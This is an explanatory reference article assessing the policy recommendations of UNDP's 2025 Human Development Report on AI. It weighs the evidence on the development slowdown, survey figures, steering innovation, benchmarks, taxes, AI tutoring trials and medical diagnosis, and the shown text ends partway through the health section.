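# Policy recommendations of the 2025 Human Development Report: innovation with intent and capabilities that count

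## What is the 2025 Human Development Report, and what does it ask for?

Human Development Reports examine how people's lives are going around the world and what might improve them. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published them roughly once a year since 1990, each on a theme. The 2025 report, *A matter of choice*, came out on 6 May 2025 and is about artificial intelligence (AI). Its last chapter contains the policy advice.

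UNDP's Human Development Report Office wrote the report, with its director, Pedro Conceição, as lead author. Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, and the economist Michael Spence chaired an advisory board that included a Rwandan minister, several academics and IBM's head of AI ethics. The governments of Japan, South Korea and Portugal gave money for the report.

Despite these official connections, the report doesn't commit anyone to its recommendations. The Office has editorial independence, and it warns at the front that the findings and recommendations "do not represent the official position of the UNDP" or of any member state on UNDP's Executive Board. Governments did not have to agree to the text, whereas they negotiated and adopted the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. UNDP does give the report some backing, since Achim Steiner, its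 head at the time, wrote the foreword and its country offices present the findings in their own countries.

### Human development and its index

The Office uses "human development" to mean the expansion of people's freedom to live lives they value and have reason to value. The idea comes mostly from the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed judging a person's situation by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Two women who earn the same wage and buy the same medicine for a sick child have different capabilities if only one of them can read the dose on the label.

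Capabilities are hard to measure, so UNDP tracks a rough stand-in, the Human Development Index (HDI). It is the geometric mean of life expectancy, years of schooling and income per person, each scaled from 0 to 1. A country at 0.800 or above is in the "very high" group. In the 2023 table, Iceland is first with 0.972, South Sudan is last with 0.388, and the world figure is 0.756. The index misses a good deal. For example, a child who spends eight years in school without learning to read adds as much to it as one who learns. This matters here because the Office advises looking past years of schooling to what pupils learn.

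### The slowdown

The Office begins with its projection that the global HDI would rise less in 2024 than in any year since records began 35 years earlier, excluding the pandemic and its immediate aftermath. The rise would be about 4.5 times smaller than the long-run average annual rise. The gap between very high HDI and low HDI countries had also widened for four years in a row, after shrinking for decades.

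UNDP's underlying worry is how poor countries will grow. Many countries have escaped poverty by manufacturing goods for export, which employed many people. UNDP sees that route narrowing under a "triple squeeze" of too little finance from abroad, fewer openings in manufacturing (partly because of automation), and trade tensions that limit exports. If AI merely speeds up automation, the route will narrow further. The Office therefore asks whether countries could use AI differently.

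The report's most alarming projection, a delay of about three decades in reaching the threshold for very high human development, is weakly supported because it extrapolates from a single year's change, from 2023 to 2024, which was itself a projection. The world would have reached the threshold by 2030 on the pre-2020 trend, and would reach it by 2033 on the 2021–2024 trend.

Later figures nonetheless support the Office's view. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports that the global index gained only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 in a typical year before the pandemic. That is the slowest progress on record outside the pandemic years, slower even than in 2024. The world is now projected to reach the threshold for very high human development around 2060.

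The newer evidence on inequality is less direct. UNDP's accompanying press release, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, puts the projected shortfall of the least developed countries at nearly 2.5 times that of the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. It also reports the first rise in the number of people in multidimensional poverty since measurement began in 2010. Both findings are consistent with a widening gap, but neither measures the same gap as the 2025 report.

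Shalal (2026), in *UN report shows historic low in progress on human development*, reported for Reuters that conflict, food insecurity and a more volatile climate had left the poorest countries further behind. UNDP's new head, Alexander De Croo, added that donors had cut official aid by nearly a third in two years. More AI would not obviously remedy any of these causes. The 2025 report's diagnosis has held up well, but that does not by itself justify its recommendations. Steiner conceded something similar in the foreword when he warned against believing that AI alone can solve development problems.

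### What people expected of AI

The Office's other starting point is an opinion poll, UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025). Between November 2024 and January 2025, it collected answers in 36 languages from more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, which together hold 63% of the world's population. UNDP's *AI in the Eyes of the World* (2025) lists about a thousand respondents in each country and names GeoPoll as the fieldwork partner. Interviewers called randomly generated telephone numbers, except in Germany and the United States, where respondents answered online. This is a reasonable way to gauge opinion quickly, although a telephone poll misses people without telephones, who are likely to be among the poorest.

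About 20% of respondents had used AI in the previous month. About two-thirds of those in low, medium and high HDI countries expected to use it for education, health or work within a year, compared with 46% in very high HDI countries. Comparing past use with expected use somewhat overstates the growth, since people were reporting what they thought likely.

On jobs, UNDP reports that 61% of respondents expected AI to help people do more (augmentation), 51% expected it to do tasks in their place (automation), and nearly four in ten expected both. But according to a note beneath the chapter's chart of these expectations, the Office counted everyone who answered "likely" or "very likely" and then added half of those who answered "neutral". The chart's three country groups average 61% and 51%, so the Office almost certainly counted the headline figures the same way.

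If a share N of respondents chose "neutral", the published figure is N/2 higher than the share who called the outcome likely. With a hypothetical N of 20%, augmentation would fall from 61% to 51% and automation from 51% to 41%. Fewer than half expect automation if more than about 2% of people were neutral, which is nearly certain in a poll of this kind. Augmentation keeps its majority unless N exceeds 22%, and its ten-point lead remains if similar numbers were neutral on both questions. Treating a neutral answer as half an expectation is defensible, but the Office did not do so consistently. For a different chart, on how confidence in AI grows with use, it counted only the "likely" and "very likely" answers.

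The wording of the poll questions weakens the comparison more than the arithmetic does. For "automation", the pollsters asked whether AI would significantly change or replace the respondent's current job. A nurse who expects AI to take over her paperwork and leave her more time with patients could truthfully say yes. For "augmentation", they asked whether AI would help the respondent find new job roles that do not yet exist, which is different from helping someone do more in their current job. Only just over two in five respondents were in the workforce, according to UNDP's profile of them. The poll does support the Office's claim that people in poorer countries expected more change from AI than people in rich ones (57% against 40% on automation, 64% against 52% on new roles). Its support for the claim that people expected augmentation to prevail over automation is weaker, and a poll could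 not show whether they were right.

### Three directions for policy

The advice in the last chapter falls under three headings. The first is to build a complementarity economy, in which AI mostly extends what workers can do instead of replacing them. The second is "innovation with intent". The Office wants governments and others to steer AI research towards human development through incentives and new benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models). The third, "capabilities that count", covers investment in education and health, including the use of AI to improve both.

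Under the first heading, the Office worries about so-so technology, Daron Acemoğlu's term for automation that removes jobs without raising productivity much. An example would be a telephone menu that replaces a receptionist but serves callers no better. The Office's favourite counterexample is radiology. Some people predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within a decade, but demand for them grew because reading scans is only one of their tasks and the software freed time for the others. That is a fair reply to the prediction, but it covers only one occupation. The Office's own breakdown of employment supports a more cautious view, since in every HDI group the largest share of the jobs exposed to AI falls into what it calls a "big unknown", where the outcome could be augmentation or automation. The Office also relies on the claim that AI cannot frame problems as people can, but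 that was a judgement of early 2025 and the technology has advanced considerably since.

UNDP recommends collective bargaining and giving workers a say in how employers design AI systems and monitor staff. It also wants social protection and retraining for people whose work disappears, a tax system that does not favour machines over labour, and electricity and internet access for everyone. The Office suggests that the transition may need little new physical investment where electricity and internet connections already exist, but countries without them would need to invest in them. Even with those connections, workers can lack equipment. In Latin America, a substantial share of the workers whose jobs could benefit from AI do not use a computer at work.

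The chapter offers "strategic directions" to inform more detailed action elsewhere, not a programme that a ministry could adopt as it stands. The Office argues that detailed policies must fit both the context in which people use AI and what the technology can do. It also wants a framework that will remain useful as the technology changes rapidly.

This argument is partly right. A country without reliable electricity and a country with a surplus of programmers should not follow the same plan, and a rule written around the models of 2025 would have become outdated. But although the size of a training scheme and the choice of who runs it may depend on context, the Office could still say that a scheme needs an owner and a budget. Nor does context excuse vagueness about tasks that are the same everywhere, such as drawing up a new benchmark. The Office also describes its own framework as "actionable",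 so readers can fairly check whether it is.

One way to check is to put five questions to each recommendation:

- Who should act?
- With what instrument, such as a law, a tax or a grant?
- What measurable result should follow?
- By what date?
- Who pays?

This actionability test is this reference's own, not UNDP's. In the advice on social protection, for example, the instrument is clear enough in outline and the actor is presumably the national government, but there is no target, date or source of money beyond a general hope that better tax collection will leave governments more to spend. By contrast, the actor, result and date are all explicit in a project that De Croo cited at the launch of the 2026 report, in which the Organization of Eastern Caribbean States aims to protect 30% of land and ocean by 2030. An office with no authority over governments cannot set their deadlines or budgets,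 so a missing date is a smaller fault than a missing actor.

### Reception

Launch coverage focused on the slowdown and the survey. UN News' *'Alarming' slowdown in human development* (2025) led with stalled progress and said AI could improve millions of lives if used in the right way. The Star's *Developing nations expect AI productivity boost soon, UN finds* (2025) opened with the poll and reported that 70% of people in low and medium HDI countries expected productivity gains. That figure also includes half of the neutral answers, which the article doesn't mention. Euronews (2025) covered the argument for augmentation and quoted Conceição's view that AI could be a "crucial bridge" to new knowledge and skills, given the right policies.

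In India, Down To Earth's *AI's role in global job futures unclear as Human Development Index stalls* put the uncertainty about jobs in its headline. It also reported that 14.4% of people in low, medium and high HDI countries had used AI in the past month, but that figure appears to cover only low and medium HDI countries. The figure for high HDI countries was 23.6%. *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development*, from IISD, a think tank that follows UN policy, repeated the call to mobilise people's imaginations to reshape economies. These articles summarised the report more than they judged its advice, and the warmest praise for the recommendations came from Conceição himself.

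National presentations followed over the next year. UNDP (2026) presented the report in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, on 21 April 2026 under the title "What AI Means for Kyrgyzstan". The next day, the national news agency, Kabar, ran *UNDP report warns of slowing development, highlights AI potential* (2026), which again put the faltering index and the widening gap between countries first.

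## How does the report propose to steer AI innovation?

Under the heading "innovation with intent", UNDP argues that AI can speed up invention itself. A tool that helps chemists find new dyes, for example, could bring forward every later invention in their field, whereas a better loom only makes more cloth. UNDP thinks research needs this help, citing an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It also cites evidence that new papers and patents became steadily less likely to overturn earlier work in the decades up to 2010.

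UNDP argues that companies currently have the strongest incentives to pursue rapid deployment, scale and automation, often to the detriment of transparency, fairness and inclusion. Faster invention may therefore not produce the inventions people most need. UNDP wants governments and their partners to bring what is profitable closer to what is socially valuable. It also wants scientists and artists to use AI to augment their creative work instead of automating it.

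### Does AI speed up discovery?

The chapter's most striking evidence comes from materials science. UNDP writes that researchers with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials than the earlier trend, with 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation. In a note, UNDP cites a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Decoder gives the same figures and describes the supposed setting as a US company with more than 1,000 researchers.

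These figures are too unreliable to use. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published ten days after the UNDP report, MIT declared "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The statement names the paper but not its author, whom Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* identifies as Toner-Rodgers. Daron Acemoğlu and David Autor, MIT economists acknowledged in the paper, added that the findings should play no part in academic or public discussion. According to The Atlantic, the site that hosted the preprint then removed it.

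UNDP could hardly have known, because MIT had kept its review confidential. But it based a prominent claim on a paper that no journal had accepted, and it cited the same paper for the claim that 82% of the scientists felt less fulfilled in their work. The report's online text still includes both claims.

Part of the argument holds without the discredited paper. UNDP also cites an AI application that found 2.2 million new crystals, and archaeologists who used AI to double the number of known figurative geoglyphs (giant ground drawings) at Nazca in Peru. AI is clearly good at searching through more possibilities than people could. But much work remains between identifying a candidate crystal and making a better battery. The discredited paper supplied the only figures in this passage that linked discovery to patents and products, and that link matters most for human development. The share of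 scholarly papers that engage with AI rose from around 2% in 2015 to over 8% around 2024, but this reflects how many scientists use AI, not how much more they discover with it.

The chapter's other main example is the board game Go. In March 2016 the AI program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a later Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice. Human play had barely improved for decades, but it improved markedly after 2016. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, which tended to be good. UNDP concludes that AlphaGo inspired people to be creative, and its chart excludes the possible effect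 of memorising AlphaGo's moves.

The Go study is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, although the timing makes AI the most likely cause of the improvement. Using a program as the judge also favours players who have picked up a program's style, but this isn't a serious flaw because the programs beat every human and so are a fair guide to good play. The problem is the lesson UNDP draws from the study. Go players improved by learning from a machine that plays better without them. This supports the claim that people can learn from AI, but gives no reason to think that a person and an AI working together will outdo the AI alone.

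UNDP expects such partnerships to work because AI finds patterns in data while people come up with theories that go beyond the data. That division of labour looks much less secure than it did in 2025. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026)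 quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So this was partly augmentation and partly automation of some of the most creative work there is. A rule that reserved the creative part for the mathematician might have prevented the proof.

Evidence from ordinary laboratories also complicates the advice. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. These are scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, carried out the study with Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. If the conclusion is right, though,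 one of the most useful things a government could fund is a laboratory that runs experiments automatically, even though that would count as automation.

UNDP's warnings about AI in science have held up better than its advice. It worries that researchers will produce more results but understand less. It cites a finding that people who rely on AI summaries of web searches gain shallower knowledge and give less original advice than people who search for themselves. It also notes that AI can make individuals more creative while making their combined output less varied.

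### Private profit and social value

To illustrate the economic argument with invented numbers, suppose a firm that makes hospital software can afford only one of two projects. "Return to society" includes the firm's own return.

| Project | Return to the firm | Return to society |
|---|---|---|
| Automating | 10 | 10 |
| Augmenting | 8 | 14 |

The firm chooses to automate because its return is 10 rather than 8, although society would gain 4 more from the augmenting project. A subsidy of 3 for the augmenting project raises the firm's return from it to 11, so the firm chooses it instead. The subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the firm, so society is still 4 better off, minus the cost of raising the tax.

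Much of the explanation for why private and social returns differ in this way comes from Acemoğlu and his co-authors. An employer who replaces a worker saves the wage but doesn't bear the worker's loss of income and skills. But a firm that invents a new kind of job can't charge the other firms that copy it. Taxes can widen the gap. Acemoğlu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argued that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital, and so encourages firms to automate tasks even where the gain in productivity is small. This can make so-so technology profitable. Research also builds on earlier work, so years spent on automation make the next automation project cheaper, and an early push in another direction can have lasting effects.

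The best objection is that the government doesn't know the numbers in the right-hand column. If the augmenting project were worth 9 to society, the same subsidy would leave society worse off by 1. Firms know their own projects better than officials do, and they have a reason to mislead officials. A firm that persuades officials to call its automating project "augmenting" still builds that project and collects 13 for it. AI makes the label especially hard to check, because a model that drafts a radiologist's reports this year may write them alone next year. As the automated laboratory suggests, even an accurate label is a poor guide to social value.

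Supporters of steering can reply that governments often fund research without knowing what it will return, and that doing nothing isn't neutral if taxes already favour machines. This reply works better for tax reform than for subsidies aimed at particular kinds of AI, because removing a known bias takes less knowledge than choosing between projects. The best evidence on subsidies that UNDP cites is a study of Finnish firms by Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022), who found that subsidies for advanced technology led to more innovation, revenue and employment. But the money went mostly on factory machinery, and the programme did not single out machines that augment workers, so the study supports helping firms to modernise more than it supports steering them.

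### Benchmarks for human development

Better measurement could supply some of the missing knowledge. UNDP says AI developers need a measure of human development to use alongside their technical scores. It compares this to its earlier challenge to national income as the measure of progress, which led to the Human Development Index (HDI).

Chapter 4 of the report says that many existing benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, and that developers can game them. For example, passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work. UNDP also says that current benchmarks cover only English and reflect Western cultures. The main problem is that a higher score doesn't show whether the people who use a system can do more of what they value. The Office therefore wants benchmarks for wellbeing, opportunity and agency, meaning people's ability to pursue their own goals. It wants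 these to report more than a single number, and points to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a benchmark that scores models on seven measures, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity, across 16 core scenarios, so that a gain on one measure can't hide a loss on another.

UNDP proposes a coalition of different kinds of organisations to design and promote the new benchmarks. On the actionability test, the proposal has a clear instrument but lacks almost everything else. The chapter says that new benchmarks "should be researched and deployed" without saying by whom, and it gives the coalition no convener, deadline or budget. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) relays a similar complaint about the whole report from Juan Grigera of King's College London, who objects that its "we" treats humanity as one decision-maker, when a worker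 dismissed by an algorithm has no part in the decision. The complaint applies especially to the coalition, because its members would decide what counts as a good life.

To win support for the idea, UNDP planned an hour-long session at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, with the coalition as a key focus. Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Launch Award Event 184* (2025) lists Conceição and possible speakers from the University of Pretoria, IBM, Norway's aid agency and civil society. Three of them were still unconfirmed, and two of those three had sat on the report's advisory board. No coalition on benchmarks seems to have followed. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* describes a growing coalition around the Hamburg Declaration of 2025, but its purpose is to put principles of responsible AI into practice. The Office can evidently create an index itself, since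 it has meanwhile launched one on a different subject, the Nature Relationship Index, with which UNDP scored 152 countries and territories in December 2026.

Other people have already built benchmarks of human benefit without a coalition. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced 1,229 questions covering seven areas of life, such as character, relationships and finance. AI models acting as expert judges grade each answer on every area it touches, so financial advice can lose marks for its effect on character. In defence of this method, the paper cites research in which AI judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the judges are consistent, but it doesn't settle whose idea of a good life they should apply. The framework came from researchers at Harvard working with Barna and Gloo, two American organisations that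 deal largely with churches, which is a narrower group than the coalition UNDP had in mind.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's agency, for example by asking what a user wants when a request is unclear. Its main finding is that models that improve on standard tests do not consistently get better at supporting agency. This supports UNDP's case, since it means existing benchmarks miss something the Office cares about.

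The closest thing to a joint effort is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), whose developers worked with the organisations behind KORA Bench and HumaneBench. They found that some existing tests cover only harms to avoid while others emphasise benefits to promote, so they included both. A judge reads each finished conversation and checks for both the presence of good behaviour and the absence of harmful behaviour.

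All three grade what a model writes. But Chapter 4 argues that a system's effects depend on the people and institutions that use it, and UNDP asks for research that observes people using AI in different settings. A chatbot might encourage a pupil well and the pupil might still not learn to read. To find out, researchers would have to give the chatbot to some schools and not others, then test the children. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive. But they would give a government a much better idea than any graded conversation of whether a project is worth 14 or 9.

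A coalition for a single field might be easier to organise, because people who work on hunger, for example, can probably agree on what to measure more quickly than people who have to agree on human flourishing. Aspen Digital's *Reclaiming AI for Development* also raises the concern that benchmarks will repeat the narrow goals of the past, and its response is to bring food security practitioners and technologists together to write a research agenda.

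### Taxes, purchasing and payment by results

UNDP prefers a broad tax on capital income to a "robot tax". It says that taxing one technology may hold back innovation in that field, whereas a capital income tax may be both efficient and fair. A broad tax also avoids the need to define what counts as a robot.

However, a broad tax steers innovation only weakly. If the hospital-software firm pays 20% on the return from either project, it still automates, because it keeps 8 from automating and 6.4 from augmenting. The tax would change the firm's choice only if automating used much more capital, or if the government used the revenue to cut taxes on employment. Yet UNDP also wants tax policy to discourage investment in automation that displaces workers. Acemoğlu, Manera and Restrepo are less opposed to a narrower tax on automation, which they find can help where a government cannot fully reform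 its taxes on labour and capital.

The tax proposal does fairly well on the actionability test, because finance ministries would carry it out, the instrument is specified and it raises its own money. UNDP says taxation has positive effects on growth above a tax-to-GDP ratio of 15%, but that threshold applies to revenue in general and has no date attached. UNDP gives no rate for the capital income tax and no measure of whether it has shifted research towards augmentation.

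The other incentives share a single sentence in the chapter, although they work quite differently:

- With public procurement, a government uses its own purchases to create demand. A health ministry could refuse to buy diagnostic software that nurses can't question or overrule.
- In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try out a product under supervision, with some rules relaxed. This can produce evidence about a product but gives the firm no particular reason to build a socially useful one.
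- Outcome-based funding pays for results, such as the number of pupils who reach a reading standard.

Payment by results is the best answer to the knowledge problem, because officials don't have to predict which project will work. But they must measure the results honestly and stop suppliers from choosing pupils who would have passed anyway. UNDP doesn't say who should use which of these tools, for what purpose or with what budget.

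UNDP notes that only the governments of the United States and China spend more on research and development than any one of the five largest US technology companies. Few governments could subsidise those companies heavily enough to change what they work on. A small country has more influence as a customer for school and hospital software, so procurement is probably the most practical of the proposals for the countries that most concern the Office.

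UNDP also recommends partnerships between governments, companies and universities. Its examples include AI Sweden, a network of more than 150 organisations, and South Korea, which it credits with more than 1,500 AI patent filings in the first ten months of 2024. It concludes from these examples that partnerships offer a structured and scalable way to make AI safe and fair. The examples don't support a conclusion that strong, because the number of members or patent filings doesn't measure whether anyone's life improved.

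### Safety research and small language models

The remaining proposals concern what researchers should study. UNDP wants more work on AI safety, which it takes to include fairness and bias as well as robustness and alignment with human values. It says only about 2% of AI research is on safety. The figure comes from a 2024 analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University. UNDP's note refers to about 1.2 million AI articles published between 2017 and 2022, which would put the number on safety at roughly 24,000.

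The count stops just as chatbots were coming into general use, so today's share may differ. It also leaves out spending, staff and unpublished company work. A small share doesn't prove neglect either, since the right amount depends on what further research would achieve. UNDP's view that safety gets too little attention for a technology this important is reasonable, but the 2% figure is weak evidence for it. The recommendation names no funder, target or date. That is a missed opportunity, because the Office already had a baseline and could have asked public research funders to devote, say, a tenth of their AI grants to safety by 2030.

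The report's most concrete research proposal is small language models. Developers design them for particular uses, and some can run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection. UNDP argues that this makes them cheaper, more private and better suited to places with unreliable connections. Its example is InkubaLM, a model for African languages that the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024. It has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of what the largest models have.

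UNDP says InkubaLM performs as well as larger models, but it doesn't say which ones. The comparison was with other open models of the time on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, so it doesn't show that InkubaLM matches the leading models of 2026 on harder problems. A health worker with no signal is better off with a modest model that works offline than with an excellent one they can't reach. Where the connection is good, a larger model may well serve the same person better, so the case for small models depends more on local conditions than the chapter suggests.

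The proposal again lacks a funder and a target, though this work has gone ahead. BMZ Digital.Global's *Artificial Intelligence for the SDGs* (2026) reports that organisations behind the Hamburg Declaration have deployed open-source models for 61 African languages. That figure doesn't show how many people the models have helped. If benchmarks are as heavily tied to English as UNDP says, speakers of many of those languages may have no reliable way to tell how good the models are.

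## What does it recommend for education and health, and does the evidence support it?

Most of the world's children now go to primary school, but many learn little there. UNDP reports that around 40% of children worldwide reach basic skills in mathematics and science, ranging from about 4% in low HDI countries to 67% in very high HDI ones. These figures include children who are out of school, which partly explains why the global figure is lower than another in the report's notes, which estimates that 58% of pupils had reached minimum proficiency in reading by 2019.

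UNDP distinguishes basic capabilities, which are minimum achievements such as attending school or surviving infancy, from more demanding enhanced capabilities, such as reasoning well or staying healthy into old age. Gaps between countries in basic capabilities have been narrowing, while gaps in enhanced capabilities persist or grow. For example, countries' average years of schooling converged between 2000 and 2015, but diverged when adjusted for literacy skills. Gaps in infant mortality have narrowed, while gaps in mortality at older ages have widened.

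This is why the advice under "capabilities that count" puts the quality of schooling before its quantity. UNDP also expects AI to change which skills matter, and highlights three kinds of thinking. Critical thinking means weighing information and making decisions that fit one's values. Creative thinking means producing original ideas and improving them. Relational thinking means taking account of one's dependence on other people, society and nature.

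UNDP's evidence for teaching critical thinking uses 15-year-olds' scores in mathematics, reading and science as a stand-in for critical thinking. Students with the lowest scores were over three times as likely as those with the highest to trust everything they read online or to distrust all of it. This finding supports teaching those three subjects well more than it supports adding a separate course in critical thinking.

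### Extending what already works

UNDP recommends that schools use AI to spread teaching methods known to work, rather than for its own sake. It says teachers and pupils should treat AI as a companion and not as "a crutch".

Structured pedagogy, one of the proven methods, is a package of lesson plans, textbooks, teacher training and regular coaching designed to fit together. Another, teaching at the right level, groups children by what they can do rather than by age for part of the day. A ten-year-old who can't yet subtract then practises subtraction instead of sitting through a lesson on fractions.

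UNDP says the benefits of such methods are 65 times their cost at scale in low- and middle-income countries. It credits the figure to Angrist and Meager (2023), in *Implementation Matters*. But the number almost certainly originates in a separate cost-benefit analysis, which covers low- and lower-middle-income countries and arrives at exactly 65 for the two methods together. That analysis gives these estimates for one year of teaching at the age of eight:

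| Method | Gain in test scores (standard deviations) | Cost per child | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured pedagogy | 0.13 | $7.75 | $105 |
| Teaching at the right level, with adaptive software | 0.275 | $26.64 | $65 |
| Teaching at the right level, without technology | 0.15 | $19.53 | $48 |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would lift a pupil from the middle of the range past about 8% of the others. The economists assume that each standard deviation raises a person's income by 20% from age 18 to 64. They put the present value of a lifetime's income at about $30,000, discounting future earnings by 8% a year. Structured pedagogy therefore adds 2.6% of $30,000, or $780, which is about 100 times its cost. The published ratio is slightly higher because $30,000 is a rounded figure. If the children are divided equally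 among the three approaches, the average benefit is $1,160 and the average cost is $17.97, a ratio of about 65.

The weakest assumption is the 20%, which comes from comparing people with different test scores, not from following the children in a trial into adulthood. The ratio also depends on governments running the programmes as well as they were run in the original studies. Even if three-quarters of the benefit vanished, each dollar would still return about $16, so the conclusion that these methods are excellent value is much more reliable than the exact ratio.

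However, none of this is evidence for generative AI. The studies behind the software estimate predate today's chatbots, and the method with the best return doesn't give pupils computers.

UNDP notes that giving children laptops to use at home in Costa Rica and Peru had no notable effect on their school results or cognitive skills. More generally, adding one input to a school rarely helps if the teaching stays the same. Indonesia doubled the base pay of teachers who passed an undemanding certification, but their pupils learned no more. By contrast, curriculum-based videos in two Pakistani trials raised scores more when teachers were involved than when pupils only watched.

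### Do AI tutors help?

The strongest case for AI in schools is that it could give individual help to children whose families can't afford a tutor. UNDP cites trials in Ghana and Nigeria as evidence that this works. The results are encouraging, but neither trial shows quite what it appears to.

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp on a basic phone, in Ghana. Five of 11 schools, chosen at random, used it for two half-hour sessions a week between February and August 2023. On a 35-question test, pupils with Rori improved by 5.1 questions and the others by 2.1, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. Rori's running cost was about $5 per pupil.

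The main problem is that Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools but analysed the 477 pupils as if each had been assigned separately. Pupils in the same school share teachers and disruptions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separately assigned pupils would. If a tenth of the variation in progress came from differences between schools, the 95% confidence interval for Rori's three-question advantage would run from just below zero to about six.

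The Rori schools also lost about 30% of their pupils between the two tests, compared with 20% in the other schools, and the pupils who left had started with lower scores. This could have made Rori look more effective than it was. One of the researchers works for Rising Academies, which created Rori and runs the schools.

The Nigerian trial is more convincing because it assigned individual pupils at random. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues invited first-year senior secondary pupils at nine public schools in Benin City to join an after-school English programme. About half were interested, and the researchers chose participants from these at random. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, using Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. ICTworks reports that 800 pupils attended, and that teachers began each session with a suggested prompt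 and ended it with a discussion.

Scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on a test that covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, but the gain in English alone was 0.23. In December 2025 the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) confirmed that the data and code produce the published results. This check rules out calculation errors, but it didn't repeat the experiment with new pupils.

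The World Bank's *People-centered AI in education* describes the gain from six weeks' work as roughly 1.5 to 2 years of typical schooling. That estimate depends as much on how little pupils in poorer countries typically learn in a whole school year, about 0.15 standard deviations, as on the chatbot's effect. Dividing the gains of 0.23 and 0.31 by 0.15 gives about 1.5 and 2.

Neither trial separates the effect of AI from the effects of extra practice and, in Nigeria, up to 18 hours with a teacher. The comparison pupils in Ghana got no extra mathematics, and those in Nigeria did not attend the extra English sessions. A ministry therefore can't tell from these trials whether an AI tutor would help pupils more than a good workbook.

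*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Türkiye in which nearly a thousand high-school pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or without AI. Both chatbots greatly improved pupils' scores during practice. But when the pupils later took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The version with hints largely removed this harm, but its users did no better than pupils who had practised without AI.

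*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a British trial with a more demanding comparison. The trial assigned 165 pupils in five secondary schools to receive help by chat from either human tutors or an AI model. Expert tutors checked every message the model drafted and could rewrite it. Pupils with the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The trial was small, and the companies were testing their own product. The result still suggests that supervised AI can match human tutoring, but a school with no tutors would have no one to check the messages.

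These results are reasonably consistent. Extra practice with AI seems to help pupils who would otherwise get no extra help, especially when a teacher is present, but AI can do harm when it replaces practice that pupils would have done themselves. UNDP is therefore right to warn against using AI as a crutch, but it could have given schools more practical advice by telling them to choose tools that withhold the answer and to test pupils without those tools.

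### AI and scarce medical expertise

The gaps in health are as wide as those in education. UNDP puts life expectancy at 55 years in Nigeria and 85 in Japan, and says around half the world's population lacks full coverage of essential health services. It wants AI to extend scarce expertise, for example by helping community health workers screen for breast cancer.

UNDP's conditions are that health organisations test AI before using it, train their staff and tell patients how it affects decisions about their care. They should also keep checking for bias, because a system that is fair at first may become unfair as its patients and uses change. The concern about bias is well founded. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen through a fingertip, overestimate oxygen levels in non-white patients, so software that relies on their readings could miss people who need treatment. A model trained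 mostly on pale skin may be worse at recognising melanoma on dark skin.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with this policy comes from a trial that UNDP itself cites. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. According to the figures in UNDP's notes, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 90%.

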